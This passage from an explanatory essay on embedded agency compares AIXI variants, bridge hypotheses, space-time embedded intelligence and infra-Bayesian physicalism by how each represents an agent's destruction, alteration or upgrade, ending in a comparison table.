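The Cartesian boundary protects AIXI from this problem, because AIXI never forms a belief about which action it will take. Self-reflective AIXI lacks that protection. It assigns every finite history a nonzero probability, so it never divides by 0. But Wyeth considers it an open question what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to 0, for example after the agent has read its own source code.

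### Starting from the physical world

Bensinger would replace AIXI's way of forming hypotheses. Each hypothesis would describe a physical world and include a bridge hypothesis, a rule that links part of that world to the agent's own experience. In *The Problem with AIXI*, his example is a hallucinogen he has never tried. He can study what it does to other people's brains, use the bridges he accepts in his own case to infer what those people experience, and then draw conclusions about himself. A robot could similarly have a bridge from the chip in its head to its own choices. If it predicted that an anvil would crush the chip, the bridge would let it predict the effect on its choices.

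AIXI's defenders can correctly object that its programs already contain bridges for percepts, such as a rule for reading them off a simulated camera. But the objection fails for actions, because the programs don't need a rule for reading actions off a chip. Bensinger's idea would supply such a rule, but it covers only what a hypothesis should contain, not how the agent should choose. An agent with a good bridge to its own choices would also face the five-and-ten problem.

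Orseau and Ring removed the boundary most completely, in their 2012 paper on space-time embedded intelligence. In the most extreme version of their model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. It has no channels of its own for actions and percepts, and the environment can copy, run or overwrite it like anything else on the tape. Roughly, the best agent of at most $l$ bits is

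$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \,:\, \ell(\pi)\,\le\, l}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\text{total utility} \mid \text{the environment starts with } \pi \text{ in it}\,\bigr]$$

This measure rules out the Cartesian error because it is based on what actually happens to the bits. A program that deletes its own files for a small bonus gets a low score, and a program that thinks too slowly also loses points.

But the formula only ranks agents that someone has already written. There are $2^{1000}$ possible agents of 1,000 bits, and the formula doesn't help us find a good one or work out what it would believe. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

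Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what programs would output. The agent can use a hypothesis about how the two fit together to work out which programs the universe is running. It then considers what would follow from each output its own program might give. If an anvil crushes the only computer running that program, the program's later outputs affect nothing, so the agent can see that it would lose its influence on the world.

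The "infra-Bayesian" part is for agents that can't describe their whole world. Such an agent may know only that the chance of a red light is between 40% and 70%. It keeps every probability in that range and prepares for the worst one, so it values a bet that earns 1 point on red at 0.4 points.

An awkward consequence of the theory, known as the monotonicity principle, is that an agent can't treat the running of a program as bad in itself. Its designers could have it value keeping a useful program running, but they couldn't simply give it the goal that a certain virus should never run. Wyeth finds the infra-Bayesian approach more promising the more he studies it. His reservation is that it aims at particular algorithms with provable guarantees, and a superintelligent agent might have found better ones.

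### Building on AIXI or starting again

Wyeth thinks work on embedded agency should build on AIXI, because many research programmes in the field already start from it and the researchers involved would benefit from understanding it well. He and Hutter think the most direct modifications of AIXI have been seriously neglected.

Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI "a bit of a foil", but they also take inspiration from it. It lets them understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. But they doubt that AIXI's kind of reasoning can work for her. Emmy is smaller than the world she lives in, so she can't store even one complete and correct description of it. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that fit, and every hypothesis she can hold is false.

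Reflective oracles seem to answer this, because they let an agent's hypothesis class include the true world with the agent in it. But they do so by giving the agent unlimited computing power, which Emmy lacks. Wyeth now accepts that the theory of AIXI can't directly deal with limited computation. He maintains that some problems of embeddedness have nothing to do with such limits, and his main example is an environment that corrupts the agent's code.

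He seems right about corruption. An agent with unlimited computing power can foresee that a button will jam its controller, as long as it replaces the later maxima with a forecast of what it will actually do. Upgrades are harder to separate from limited computation. An ideal agent gains nothing from a faster processor, so a theory of ideal agents can include the fact that success rates rise after an upgrade but can't explain why. Explaining it requires a theory of how an agent reasons when it can't finish the calculation, and on this point Demski and Garrabrant have the stronger case.

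The table shows whether each proposal can represent the effect of a change on the agent's own later choices:

| Proposal | Destruction | Alteration | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Only as an end to percepts or reward | In its predictions, but not in its plans | In its predictions, but not in its plans |
| Reflective AIXI | Only as an end to reward | No, except in copies of itself | No, except in copies of itself |
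| Self-AIXI | Yes, as later actions that achieve nothing | Yes, as a change in its predicted actions | Yes, as better predicted actions |
| Self-reflective AIXI | As for Self-AIXI | Yes, but it can't correct for swapped commands | As for Self-AIXI |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Yes, and it can learn from similar machines | Yes, in the same way | Yes, in the same way |
| Bridge hypotheses | Yes, but without a rule for choosing actions | Yes, with the same gap | Yes, with the same gap |
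| Space-time embedded intelligence | Yes, in the agent's score | Yes, in the agent's score | Yes, including gains in speed |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes, the universe stops running its program | Yes, the universe runs a different program | Yes, if the upgrade is a different program |
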